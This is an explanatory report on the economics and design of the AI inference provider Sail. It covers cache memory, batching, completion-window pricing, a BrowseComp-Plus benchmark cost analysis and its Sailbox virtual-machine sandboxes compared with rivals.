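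Later work suggests that holding caches in GPU memory works poorly when many agents share a GPU. In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran up to 20 agents on one H100. Once they had loaded a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, about 32 GB of memory remained. That could hold the caches for six histories of 50,000 tokens, but the caches of 20 agents took up about 127 GB. With vLLM as the baseline, up to half of the agents were waiting for their caches to load at any time.

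TripleKV stores the caches on a solid-state drive, predicts when each tool will finish, and copies the agent's cache into ordinary memory shortly before then. It copies the cache into GPU memory only when the agent is ready to run. More than 90% of its predictions were within a second of the actual time. TripleKV cut the share of requests that had to wait for the drive from 45–76% to less than 10%. The slowest 5% of responses started 1.5 to 7 times sooner than with earlier systems designed for agents, including Continuum.

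An unattended agent can easily wait the 1 to 2.5 seconds it takes to read a large cache from the drive. The delay may still be a problem for the provider, because vLLM reserves GPU memory for a request while its cache is loading, and no other request can use that memory. So these methods still matter to a company like Sail, even though its customers don't mind the delay. If a provider also makes each turn wait in a queue, it has to store the caches for longer or run more prefill.

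### Idle hours and cheaper machines

Batching increases the number of tokens a machine produces while it is busy. A provider can also lower its costs without generating tokens more slowly, by keeping the machine busy for more of the day or paying less for it.

Suppose the GPU in the example always runs batches of fifty but has work only 40% of the time. The provider pays for the idle hours too, so the cost per million tokens is $1.04, compared with $0.42 if the machine were always busy. If customers who can wait let their jobs run during quiet periods and the machine is busy 80% of the time, the cost falls to $0.52. If the provider can also rent the machine for $1.50 an hour, it falls to $0.26. Together, the two changes cut the cost by a factor of four, and every customer still gets 40 tokens per second.

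Published hardware costs usually leave out downtime and underuse. Patel and colleagues say their estimates of providers' profit margins don't account for either. A chat service needs spare machines for its busiest hours because it can't make its users wait until night. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has tried to spread out demand by lowering usage limits at peak times and rewarding customers for working outside them.

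Sail claims gains of all three kinds. In a statement that SiliconANGLE quoted, Movva credited the company's efficiency to its choice of chips, its own inference software and a controller that keeps every computer in use. Sail also advertises "reliable service over unreliable compute", which suggests that it uses spot capacity, meaning spare computers that the owner rents out cheaply but can take back at short notice. Sail hasn't published how much each of these affects its prices.

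The three gains involve different kinds of delay. Larger batches add a few hundredths of a second to each token, looser rules for prefill may add seconds or minutes to a turn, and moving work to quiet periods can delay it by hours. Spot capacity can be interrupted, which adds to the cost of long histories. If the owner takes back a GPU, every cache in its memory is lost unless the provider has a copy elsewhere. With seven agents on the hypothetical machine, a replacement GPU would spend more than two minutes rebuilding the caches and produce no output during that time.

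## Completion windows: prices that depend on waiting time

A completion window is the setting by which a Sail customer says how long a request may wait, in return for a lower price. The customer chooses a window for each request, so one agent can use different windows at different turns. In November 2026 Sail Research offered three, and had started calling them service tiers:

| Window | Target speed (tokens per second) | Uses Sail suggests | Stated discount against other providers |
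|---|---|---|---|
| asap (default) | 50–100 | Chat interfaces, real-time interaction | 30–70% |
| balanced | 30–50 | Subagents, frequent routines | 45–80% |
| flex | 10–20 | Long-horizon agents, large evaluations | 55–85% |

The speeds are only targets. Sail Research lists guarantees of speed and uptime only under its Enterprise plan, whose price each customer negotiates.

Batching alone probably doesn't explain why flex is so slow. The hypothetical GPU in the earlier batching example never fell below 34 tokens per second, even when its memory was full. Sail hasn't explained the difference, but it may run flex requests on older chips with slower memory, or pause them while it processes other customers' input.

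### From submission to result

The customer's program sends Sail a request that names the model and the window, and Sail first decides whether to accept it. Sail Research's *Rate limits* describes two caps on the input tokens a model will accept per minute, one for each customer organization and one that all customers share. If a request would exceed either cap, Sail rejects it before doing any work and says how long to wait before retrying. Cached input reduces a request's count, which helps agents with long histories. Batches are exempt from the caps.

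In June, Sail Research told customers that they wouldn't have to apply for higher limits before scaling up. By September, it had set these caps, and customers who needed higher limits had to contact support.

Sail Research handles an accepted request differently depending on its window. For asap requests, Sail briefly looks for a free machine and returns an error if it can't find one, so the customer's program has to try again. For balanced requests, the program can either hold the connection open until the model starts writing or submit the request in the background, in which case Sail acknowledges it immediately and the program collects the answer later. Flex requests always run in the background, and Sail queues them until it has capacity for that customer.

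Sail has published little about how it chooses a machine. Tunguz, whose firm invested in Sail, wrote that the company uses spot capacity when it is available and otherwise moves to reliable machines. He also described Sail as packing queued requests into idle capacity. Flex gives the company the most room to do this, because a request that can wait ten minutes may still be in the queue when a cheap machine becomes available. Some of the machines are presumably outside the United States, since Sail charges 10% or 20% extra to keep requests in the country, an option it offers only on paid plans.

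If a machine fails partway through an answer, Sail can run the request again. This is easier for background requests, because the customer hasn't seen any of the unfinished answer and notices only a delay. Sail Research warns that when a customer is receiving tokens as the model writes them, the stream does not yet continue after a failed attempt, so the customer's program has to handle the interruption. Background requests are therefore better suited to spot capacity.

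To collect a background result, the program can check repeatedly whether the request has finished, or it can give Sail a web address to notify. According to Sail Research's *Idempotency*, a result can expire ten minutes after the program first reads it, or 24 hours after the request if the program never reads it. If the program crashes after reading a result but before saving it, the customer may have to pay for the work again.

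The program can also lose its connection before Sail confirms that it accepted the request. If the program attaches a unique key to each request and reuses that key when it retries, Sail returns the existing request instead of starting and charging for a second one. The keys last for 24 hours.

Flex, the cheapest window, also has the most restrictions. To use it, a program built on OpenAI's older Chat Completions format or Anthropic's Messages format has to switch to OpenAI's newer Responses format in background mode, or submit a batch. In September, Sail Research's *Completion windows* still allowed flex with Chat Completions and Messages but warned that the connection might time out before the answer was ready.

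Asap doesn't work in background mode, in batches or with custom tools (a special type of tool in OpenAI's format). Batches always use flex and can hold up to 100,000 requests each, according to Sail Research's *Sending requests at scale*. Models that customers have adapted with their own LoRA, a small set of extra trained parameters, also run only on flex.

### Typical waits and the slowest ones

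Sail tells flex customers to expect a high 99th-percentile latency, the time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, but a much lower median and average. The first turn after a quiet period may queue, while later turns are much faster. Since Sail queues flex requests until it has capacity for that customer, it probably assigns machines to a customer who becomes active and reassigns those machines when the customer goes quiet.

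Suppose an agent's first turn queues for 20 minutes and its next 49 turns queue for five seconds each. The median wait is five seconds and the average is 29 seconds, but the 99th percentile is 20 minutes. The whole run spends about 24 minutes in the queue, which hardly matters for an overnight job. If all 50 turns queued for 20 minutes, the run would spend almost 17 hours in the queue.

Flex is therefore better suited to an agent that makes calls steadily than to one that makes a single call now and then. An assistant that checks a mailbox once an hour might start after a quiet period every time, so its typical wait could be close to the long one. The same could happen to an agent whose tools take a long time to run.

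A long wait could also raise the price. Sail guarantees to keep a request's input in its cache for 30 minutes. If the next turn arrives later, the customer may have to pay the full input price for the entire history. It isn't clear whether time in Sail's queue counts towards the 30 minutes. If it does, a flex request could lose the cached price because of a delay the customer couldn't control.

### The price of a 100-turn task

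Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, is one of the most expensive models on Sail. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns on it, and at each turn reads 20,000 new tokens and 200,000 cached ones and writes 3,000. At November's prices, the whole task costs:

| | asap | balanced | flex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million new input tokens | $3.00 | $2.40 | $1.40 |
| 20 million cached input tokens | $4.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
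| 0.3 million output tokens | $3.00 | $2.40 | $1.80 |
| **Total** | **$10.00** | **$7.80** | **$5.20** |
| Hours spent writing the output | 0.8–1.7 | 1.7–2.8 | 4.2–8.3 |

The hours are calculated from Sail's target speeds, assuming the turns happen one after another, and exclude queueing, reading the input and running tools. Flex saves $4.80, or 48%, and adds three to seven hours. Flex is an easy choice for a job that starts in the evening and is due by morning. If a developer is waiting for the result, an afternoon of their time costs far more than the $4.80 saved.

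Splitting the job can recover much of the time. If ten agents each do a tenth of it in parallel, writing the output on flex takes 25 to 50 minutes. The cost stays the same as long as the agents don't have to read much of the same material, so a customer whose work divides well can get a fairly quick result at a low price.

Losing the cache would reduce the saving. On flex, a turn costs 12 cents more if its 200,000 cached tokens have to be reread at the full input price. If this happened on 40 of the 100 turns, flex would cost as much as asap with a perfectly working cache.

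The choice of model affects the bill far more than the choice of window. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same numbers of tokens cost $0.39 on asap and about $0.23 on flex. Switching from Kimi to DeepSeek cuts the asap bill by a factor of about 26, while switching from asap to flex cuts it by a factor of less than two. Switching models only helps if the cheaper one can do the job, and a weaker model may need more turns.

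### Other companies' slow services

OpenAI's batch service also has a completion window, which OpenAI's *Batches* describes as the time within which OpenAI should process a whole batch of requests. Sail applies the idea to a single request, so an agent can get one answer, act on it and send the next request without waiting for a batch to finish.

Batch services usually charge half price for results within 24 hours. Anthropic's works this way, and most batches finish in under an hour, according to *Anthropic Message Batches*, a set of third-party notes by spinchange. Google introduced a similar half-price mode for its Gemini models in 2025. These terms suit independent requests, but not an agent's long sequence of turns.

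Sail Research's *Agent Cost Calculator* puts the cost of a 50-turn research agent at $1.37 with GLM-5.3 on flex, and $4.73 in the half-price batch tier of a closed model priced like Anthropic's Sonnet. The batch tier is of little practical use here, because 50 turns would take 50 days if each took the full 24 hours allowed. The two figures are also for different models, so part of the difference comes from choosing an open-weight model.

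OpenAI's flex tier is much closer to Sail's. It takes individual requests at batch prices, but it answers more slowly and sometimes rejects requests when capacity is short. OpenAI's example uses GPT-6 Astra with a 15-minute time limit. A company that already depends on OpenAI's models can therefore get a discount for waiting without moving to Sail or an open-weight model.

Doubleword is the most direct competitor, because it sells some of the same models at three speeds. Doubleword promises results within an hour from its middle service, called async, and within 24 hours from its batch service. It also aims to start each async call in under a minute, except during large bursts. With the prices in Doubleword's *GLM 5.3*, the 100-turn task would cost:

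| GLM-5.3 | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | $6.48 (asap) | $4.15 (balanced) | $2.94 (flex) |
| Doubleword | $9.72 (realtime) | $7.29 (async) | $4.86 (24-hour batch) |

Sail is cheaper than Doubleword at every speed, and its fastest service costs less than Doubleword's middle one. But Doubleword's two slower services have deadlines, whereas Sail's flex customers without an Enterprise contract have no guarantee of when their work will finish.

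Sail's price advantage over Doubleword disappears on DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. Doubleword's three services charge $0.09, $0.07 and $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.18, $0.14 and $0.09 per million output tokens, and Sail's prices are the same. One company may be matching the other, or both may have applied the same discounts to the same competitor's price.

Sail's stated discounts also depend on which competitors it chooses for comparison. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Sail claims savings of 70–75% by default and 83–88% on flex. It compares its prices with the standard prices of Baseten and Fireworks, leaving out cached tokens and batch discounts. Fireworks charges $0.30 per million input tokens, $1.20 per million output tokens and $0.006 per million cached input tokens, so the 100-turn task would cost $1.08 there. Sail's asap price for the task is $0.39, which is 64% lower. The saving is slightly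 smaller than advertised because Sail and Fireworks charge the same for cached input.

Other companies come much closer to Sail's price. On 1 December, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* listed a company that would charge $0.43 for the task at normal speed. Sail's asap price was only about 10% lower than that, and its flex price was 48% lower. (The listing is for the model's original September version, while Sail sells an October update.) A customer who shops around would therefore save little by choosing Sail unless they accept slower service.

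### Measurements of speed and uptime

OpenRouter publishes the speed and uptime of the companies that serve a model through it, but it doesn't list Sail for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Searches in early December found no independent measurements of Sail's service elsewhere, so the only speed figures found are the company's own targets.

On 1 December, 26 of the 33 standard listings on OpenRouter had median speeds above 100 tokens per second, the top of Sail's target range for asap. The slowest ran at 38, about twice the top speed Sail aims for on flex. Sail's target covers all its models, many of them slower to run than this DeepSeek model, so Sail may serve it faster than the target suggests. Even so, asap seems to offer ordinary or slightly slow service at a low price.

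DeepInfra, another inference company, sells a flex tier for the same model at 30% off. OpenRouter measured it at 182 tokens per second, faster than most full-price services, but customers give up reliable access in return for the discount. The tier's uptime was about 82% on 1 December, and OpenRouter had recorded 55.5% in November, when nearly all the standard services were above 98%.

Sail instead queues flex requests when it has no room for them. This is more convenient for an unattended agent, which doesn't need to keep retrying. Uptime would be a misleading way to compare the two services, because Sail could accept every flex request and still leave some waiting for hours. The useful measure would be the time from submission to finished answer, including the slowest cases. Sail customers can see this time for their own requests on a dashboard, but the company doesn't publish overall figures.

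### The move to low latency by default

In June, Sail defined its windows by the average time for a turn:

| June window | Average time per turn | Discount against asap |
|---|---|---|
| asap | Immediate | None |
| priority | About 1 minute | 30–50% |
| standard | About 5 minutes | 45–65% |
| flex | No target | 60–80% |

The June discounts look similar to November's, but Sail measured them against a different price. In November, it compared its prices with those of other providers, and asap itself was 30–70% cheaper than theirs. In June, it compared them with its own asap price, which matched what other companies typically charged, so a customer had to wait to save money.

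The prices of Z.ai's GLM models show the change. In July, Sail Research's *Pricing* listed GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens on asap, and $0.40 and $1.80 on flex. By November, its successor, GLM-5.3, cost 30% less on asap, at $0.98 and $3.08. The flex prices hadn't changed, and balanced cost the same as standard had. The 100-turn task would have cost $9.32 on asap in July and $6.48 in November, but $2.94 on flex in both months. Choosing flex over asap therefore cut the bill by a factor of 3.2 in July and 2.2 in November.

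Sail has changed the asap price at least once more. Its cost calculator gives $1.94 for its 50-turn research task on asap, only eight cents more than on balanced, whereas November's prices would make it $2.96. The calculator's figures for balanced and flex match November's prices, so Sail seems to have kept prices for the slower windows steady while experimenting with the asap price.

Sail also made asap faster. In September, its target for GLM-5.3 was only 20 to 30 tokens per second, with an average wait of under ten seconds for the first token. Long inputs could add roughly a second per thousand tokens, so an agent with a history of 142,000 tokens might wait two and a half minutes for a turn to start. That would be too slow for good chat, but Sail already suggested asap for interactive programs and had made it the default for its main models. By November, the general target was 50 to 100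 tokens per second, and Sail listed chat first among the uses for asap.

This differs greatly from how the company described itself when it announced its funding. Movva told Lazarus that it was hard to build one system for both throughput and latency, and that Sail cared only about throughput. Menon called minimizing latency "the wrong optimization for agents". Lazarus wrote that Sail couldn't power a live chatbot, although Sail was already selling an immediate service that month. Sail probably never specialized as strictly as the interviews suggested.

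Sail may have made the change to reach a wider market with the same system. Movva had already written in the funding post about opening up "the cost / latency frontier" to customers, which implies a choice of speeds. Sail's early customers also had some work that couldn't wait long, such as Detail's reviews of proposed changes. With three windows, such a customer can use one supplier for all its work, and the mix of fast and slow work could help Sail keep its machines busy.

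The less flattering explanation is that too few customers wanted to wait. Sail dropped the one-minute window, made its default service faster and cheaper, and left flex as it was. It would have had little reason to do this if more customers were willing to wait than it could serve. In June, Naganath of Kleiner Perkins saw Together AI as serving interactive chat and Sail as serving long-running agents. The change weakens that distinction because Sail now offers to serve both.

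The wider-market explanation seems somewhat more likely, because Sail still reserves its lowest prices and most generous capacity for flex and advertises mainly to developers of long-horizon agents. Sail hasn't published the share of tokens that customers send through each window, which would be much better evidence.

Waiting now accounts for less of Sail's price advantage. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Sail's flex price saves about 86 cents on the 100-turn task compared with Fireworks' standard price, but 69 cents of that saving doesn't require the customer to wait. Sail's prices alone don't show whether it has become much more efficient at running fast inference or is accepting thin margins or losses to win customers.

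## The BrowseComp-Plus test and the cost of a whole task

Low token prices don't always make a whole job cheap for the customer. The best evidence of what a job costs with Sail is a test that the company published on 22 April 2026, two months before the funding announcement. Sail's agent answered the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents, for $129. Sail said the agent's accuracy was the highest so far.

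### Token price and task cost

For each model an agent uses, the cost of a task is:

new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

*The Harness Effect* (2026) points out that the harness, the program that runs the agent, affects both the number of tokens and the price of most of them. Some attempts fail, so a fairer measure is the total cost divided by the number of correct answers.

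A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave nine models the same search tools and ran them on BrowseComp-Plus. Running the full set with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, cost $193.50, and it got 54.8% right. GPT-5's tokens are more expensive, but its run cost $94.90 and it got 74.6% right. Haiku made 41 tool calls per question, compared with 15 for GPT-5.

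The agent's design can matter as much as the model. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested two designs with GPT-5.4 mini on 100 of the benchmark's questions, and both answered 78% correctly. An agent that searched the whole document collection with command-line tools cost $1.10 per question. One that first selected a subset with a keyword search, then explored only that subset, cost $0.28.

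Total token counts are also a poor guide to cost, because cached input is cheap. In the coding runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), at the model's lowest effort setting, output made up under 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) had too little data to determine whether the price of a completed task was rising or falling across the market.

### The benchmark

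BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Agents search the live web for the answers, so the test varies somewhat with the date and the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. A single search is unlikely to find it because the clues about the authors are on other pages.

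To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and finding better ones where needed, which left 830 questions with an average of about six evidence documents each. The researchers also added distracting pages, which they found by splitting each question into about seven simpler ones and searching Google for each.

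In the paper's own tests, each search gave the agent the first 512 tokens of five documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches by meaning. Switching to Qwen3-Embedding-8B also lowered the cost of the whole run from $400 to $361, because GPT-5 needed fewer searches.

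Most of the difficulty is in finding the right documents. GPT-4.1, an older model, answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the evidence.

### Sail's orchestrator and readers

Sail's agent uses two open-weight models: GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper one from OpenAI. It works as follows:

1. GLM-5.1, the orchestrator, proposes a search.
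2. An off-the-shelf search tool returns up to 100 documents. Sail used Qwen3-Embedding-8B and BM25, the same tools as in the paper.
3. For each document, a separate call to gpt-oss-120b reads up to 8,192 tokens. This reader discards the document, summarizes its evidence or asks to see more of it.
4. GLM-5.1 receives the summaries and either searches again or answers.

GLM-5.1, the orchestrator, leaves the documents to separate readers. If it read them itself, one search could add more than 800,000 tokens to its history, and the program would have to resend them at every later turn. The readers start afresh each time, so a bad search result costs a little money but doesn't clutter the orchestrator's history. Z.ai's model card, *GLM 5.1*, describes the model as able to stay productive over hundreds of rounds, which is useful in an orchestrator.

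Sail reported these token counts for all 830 questions, in millions:

| | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (orchestrator) | 11.1 | 24.6 | 3.3 | 39.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (readers) | 6,076.3 | – | 359.5 | 6,435.8 |

The total is 6.47 billion tokens, or about 7.8 million per question, and the readers account for 99.4% of it. If every reading took the full 8,192 tokens, there were about 890 readings per question. The true number is probably higher because many documents are shorter.

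This is an unusual workload for an agent. In the coding sessions described earlier, nearly all the input came from the cache, but 94% of the tokens here were new input, so storing long histories between turns is hardly a problem. The readings for one search are also independent of each other, like the requests in a batch job, which suits a provider that wants to fill its machines. These differences make the test a weak guide to what a coding agent would save on Sail.

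Long delays could also matter more here than with Cloudflare's seven reviewers. If each of 100 readers had a 1% chance of a long delay, about 63% of searches would have at least one. Sail gave no running times for the test.

### A lead of two questions

Sail reported 90.72% accuracy, or 753 correct answers out of 830. It also reported 84.31% recall, the share of evidence documents that the agent found. The best earlier result Sail cites, from GPT-5 with a proprietary search tool, was 90.48% accuracy, or 751 correct answers.

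A lead of two questions is far too small to show which system is better. With 830 questions, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The grading adds more uncertainty because a language model, which Sail didn't name, decides whether each answer matches the correct one. When Chen and colleagues switched the judge from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-32B, GPT-5's score with the better search tool rose by 1.6 points, or 13 questions.

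Matching the best closed system with open-weight models is still impressive. According to Tevatron, which hosts the benchmark's official results, gpt-oss-120b working alone with Qwen3-Embedding-8B had reached only 57%, and GLM-4.7, a predecessor of GLM-5.1, 50%. But GLM-5.1 has no published score without the readers, so nobody outside Sail can tell how much of the improvement came from the readers and how much from the newer model.

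Letting an agent read more seems to help. LightOn's *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 used a small LightOn search model. When GPT-5 could read only the first 512 tokens of each result, it answered 79.5% of the questions correctly. When LightOn added a tool for opening whole documents, accuracy rose to 87.6% and searches per question fell from 19 to 13.

Sail credited its "better inference engine" for the result, but an inference engine affects how fast and how cheaply a model runs. The same two models in the same agent design should score about the same on any competent provider's machines. The accuracy therefore comes from the models and the agent's design, and Sail's contribution as a provider is the price.

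### The provider cost table

Sail calculated what the same token counts would have cost elsewhere:

| Provider | Orchestrator model | Reader model | Orchestrator | Readers | Total | Multiple of Sail's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | GLM-5.1 | gpt-oss-120b | $12 | $116 | $129 | 1 |
| OpenRouter | GLM-5.1 | gpt-oss-120b | $33 | $772 | $805 | 6.2 |
| Baseten | GLM-5 | gpt-oss-120b | $26 | $787 | $813 | 6.3 |
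| Fireworks | GLM-5.1 | gpt-oss-120b | $36 | $1,127 | $1,163 | 9.0 |
| Together AI | GLM-5.1 | gpt-oss-120b | $64 | $1,127 | $1,191 | 9.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Nano | $83 | $1,665 | $1,748 | 14 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | GLM-4.7 | $36 | $4,437 | $4,473 | 35 |

Sail estimated the cost on other services by multiplying its own token counts by their list prices, without running the agent on them. This is reasonable where the models are the same, but the two largest multiples in its advertised "6-35x lower cost" come from comparisons with different models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Sail acknowledges in a footnote that those models might have used more or fewer tokens and scored differently.

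The Z.ai row is the least realistic because it uses GLM-4.7, a much more expensive model, for 99% of the tokens. A customer who wanted GLM-5.1 from Z.ai could buy the gpt-oss-120b readings through OpenRouter and pay about $808 in total, or 6.3 times Sail's price.

When the reader model is the same and the orchestrator is the same or nearly the same, the cost difference ranges from 6.2 to 9.2 times. That is consistent with the "up to ten times" in the June funding announcement and is in the upper part of the three to ten times that Movva gave Lazarus. By November, Sail's largest advertised discount was 85%, a factor of 6.7.

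Nearly all of the saving comes from the price of gpt-oss-120b. Sail charged an average of 1.8 cents per million tokens for it, compared with 12 cents at OpenRouter and 17.5 cents at Fireworks and Together AI. Sail's price for GLM-5.1 was lower by a factor of only about three to five, so an agent that did most of its work on that model would have saved much less. The table doesn't show whether 1.8 cents covers Sail's costs.

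The comparison may also set Sail's prices for slow service against other providers' prices for fast service. Sail didn't say which completion window its prices were for, and customers who can wait can get discounts elsewhere too. For example, OpenAI's half-price batch rate would reduce its cost from 14 times Sail's to about 7 times.

### The value of the extra reading

Using several agents usually raises the cost of a task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that tasks cost 1.7 to 4.0 times as much with several agents, depending on the type of model. Sail's design is an extreme case. The company also published token counts for two lighter versions, in which each search returned 5 or 25 documents. The costs below are estimates that assume each model's average price per token was the same in all three runs.

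| Documents per search | Orchestrator tokens | Reader tokens | Cost on Sail | Average price per million tokens on Sail | Cost on Fireworks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 104 million | 570 million | $42 | 6.3 cents | $196 | Not published |
| 25 | 109 million | 2.3 billion | $75 | 3.1 cents | $503 | Not published |
| 100 | 39 million | 6.4 billion | $129 | 2.0 cents | $1,163 | 90.72% |

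Increasing the number of documents from 5 to 100 cuts the average price per token to a third, because more of the work goes to the cheap model, but it triples the cost of the whole task. Anyone comparing only the price per token would pick the most expensive version.

Sail left out the accuracy figures needed to judge whether the extra $87 is well spent. If the 5-document version got 70% of the questions right, the extra reading produced about 170 more correct answers, at roughly 50 cents each. If it got 88% right, the extra reading produced only 23 more, at nearly $4 each.

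The extra reading may have helped. The orchestrator, GLM-5.1, used less than half as many tokens with 100 documents per search as with 5, probably because it needed fewer searches. But its usage didn't fall between 5 and 25 documents, so Sail may also have changed something else.

The missing scores also affect the comparison between providers. A Fireworks customer could cut the bill from $1,163 to about $196 just by asking for 5 documents per search. Moving that lighter version to Sail would then cut the bill by a further factor of 4.6, about half the factor in Sail's table.

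The results of Hsu and colleagues, published a month after Sail's, give some idea of what simpler agents could do:

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of 830 questions | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.1% | $29 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | $95 | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8% | $247 | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | $292 | $0.42 |
| Sail's agent, Sail's prices | 90.7% | $129 | $0.17 |
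| Sail's agent, Fireworks' prices | 90.7% | $1,163 | $1.54 |

The tests used different search settings and probably different judges, so small differences in the results mean little. Even so, Sail's agent was more accurate than GPT-5.5 at less than half the cost.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was much cheaper per correct answer, but a customer may need answers to the questions it got wrong. Sail's agent cost $100 more and answered about 188 more questions correctly, which works out to 53 cents per extra correct answer. At Fireworks' prices, each of those would have cost about $6. This is the test's strongest argument for Sail, because it shows that cheap tokens can make a wasteful-looking design worth using.

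### Later results

Sail's score is no longer the best. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) reports 94.94% with GPT-5.4, 35 more correct answers than Sail's agent gave. Even with an older harness, GPT-5.4 reached 91.45%, also above Sail's score. Both results were judged by GPT-5.5, which could account for the smaller lead but probably not the larger one.

Sail's position on the official ranking is harder to establish. In mid-April, the best score in Tevatron's results file was 80.0%. The file did not include Sail's result or the 90.48% that Sail said it had beaten. It was evidently out of date, because it also lacked the 87.6% that LightOn had shown in first place in March. Searches in early December found no independent confirmation that Sail ever held first place.

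The new result also challenges Sail's claim that "research is a question of compute". Vuong and colleagues argue that finding the relevant lines in a passage is a matching problem, which a specialized search model can solve more cheaply than a language model. Their system retrieves 300 passages for each query and ranks them with a small model. It then gives the agent only the best snippet from each of the top ten, without repeating any it has already shown.

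With this system, GPT-5.4 made about 17 searches per question and received roughly 57,000 tokens of search results. Sail's readers processed 7.3 million input tokens per question. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, got 87.1% right with about five searches and 19,000 tokens of results. Newer models account for some of the difference, and the paper gives no dollar costs, but the results suggest that better search can replace much of the reading that Sail's design requires.

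Neither approach has solved research across larger document collections. GPT-5.4's accuracy with the new system fell to 51.3% on 232 questions using 6 million Wikipedia articles, and to 68.4% on 57 questions using 553 million documents. The tests used different questions, so collection size may not explain the whole drop. Sail has not published results for its readers on collections this large, where the first 100 documents may be less likely to include the right ones.

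## Sailboxes: virtual machines that persist and bill for active use

An agent needs a computer to edit files or run programs, and Sail's customers can use a Sailbox for this.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026), a coding agent typically copies a code repository, installs the packages it needs, edits files, runs tests, starts a server and inspects the results. On a developer's laptop, the same commands could reach files and services unrelated to the task. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake, or from malicious instructions hidden in a web page the agent has read. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents tools that restrict an agent's commands to the folders and internet hosts its user has allowed.

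A sandbox can also keep credentials away from the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* explains that agents often need private services but can't be trusted with the credentials. Cloudflare's system adds the credentials to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent never sees them. Sail offers the same feature.

Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines, and both divide one physical computer among several users. Containers share the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a program that breaks that kernel stays confined to the virtual machine, but a virtual machine usually takes longer to start and uses more memory. Modal, a cloud company, runs its sandboxes as containers with gVisor, software that sits between a program and the shared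 kernel. Sailboxes are virtual machines, and so are the sandboxes in Cloudflare's *Sandbox*.

### Sailboxes and their rivals

When Sail Research introduced the Sailbox in April, it said that most existing sandboxes charged customers while an agent waited for a model to reply, that few could run indefinitely, and that developers had to write their own code to recover from failures. By December, the first two criticisms no longer applied to several of the main rivals.

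The table compares the services. A vCPU is a virtual processor, often equivalent to half a physical core. The last column shows the cost of running a sandbox for 24 hours for a hypothetical agent that needs at most 2 vCPUs and 4 GB of memory and uses 0.5 vCPU and 1 GB on average. This cost excludes disk space, subscriptions and creation fees.

| Service | Longest unbroken run | Start time | Price per vCPU-hour | Price per GB-hour of memory | Example day |
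|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailbox | No limit | Under 3 s | $0.015, used | $0.008, used | $0.37 |
| Modal | 24 hours | Under 1 s | $0.071, used | $0.024, used | $1.43 |
| Cloudflare | No limit | Under 3 s | $0.072, used | $0.009, reserved | $1.73 |
| Vercel | 24 hours | Under 1 s | $0.128, used | $0.0212, reserved | $3.57 |
| E2B | 24 hours | Under 1 s | $0.0504, reserved | $0.0162, reserved | $3.97 |
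| Daytona | No limit | Under 0.5 s | $0.0504, reserved | $0.0162, reserved | $3.97 |

The figures come from the companies' own pages where possible. The rest, including several of the rivals' start times, come from *What are Sailboxes?*, Sail Research's September comparison.

The 24-hour limits apply to each continuous run of a sandbox rather than to its total lifetime. E2B's *Billing & limits* explains that pausing a sandbox resets the clock, and that E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely for free. Vercel likewise applies its limit to a single session and describes a sandbox's total lifetime as effectively unbounded. Sail's September comparison gave Vercel's limit as five hours, but Vercel has since raised it to 24.

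What survives the break matters more for a long job. E2B saves files, memory and running programs, and resumes in about a second, although anyone connected to the sandbox has to reconnect. Vercel saves only the files and starts a fresh session from them, so the agent has to restart its programs. Modal recommends the same approach for jobs longer than 24 hours. It can also save memory, but those copies expire after seven days, according to Modal's *Snapshots*. Daytona's *Persistence* covers both files and memory, though Sail describes Daytona's memory snapshots as experimental in its comparison.

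Billing for active processor time isn't unique to Sail either. Cloudflare's *New CPU Pricing for Containers and Sandboxes* (2025) announced it in November 2025, before Sail had a product on sale. In Cloudflare's example, the processor charge for running a one-vCPU machine for an hour at 20% use falls from 7.2 cents to about 1.4 cents. Vercel's processor billing also excludes time spent waiting for a model. Modal charges for the resources a customer reserves or those the sandbox uses, whichever is larger. It recommends a very small reservation, so most customers pay roughly for what they use.

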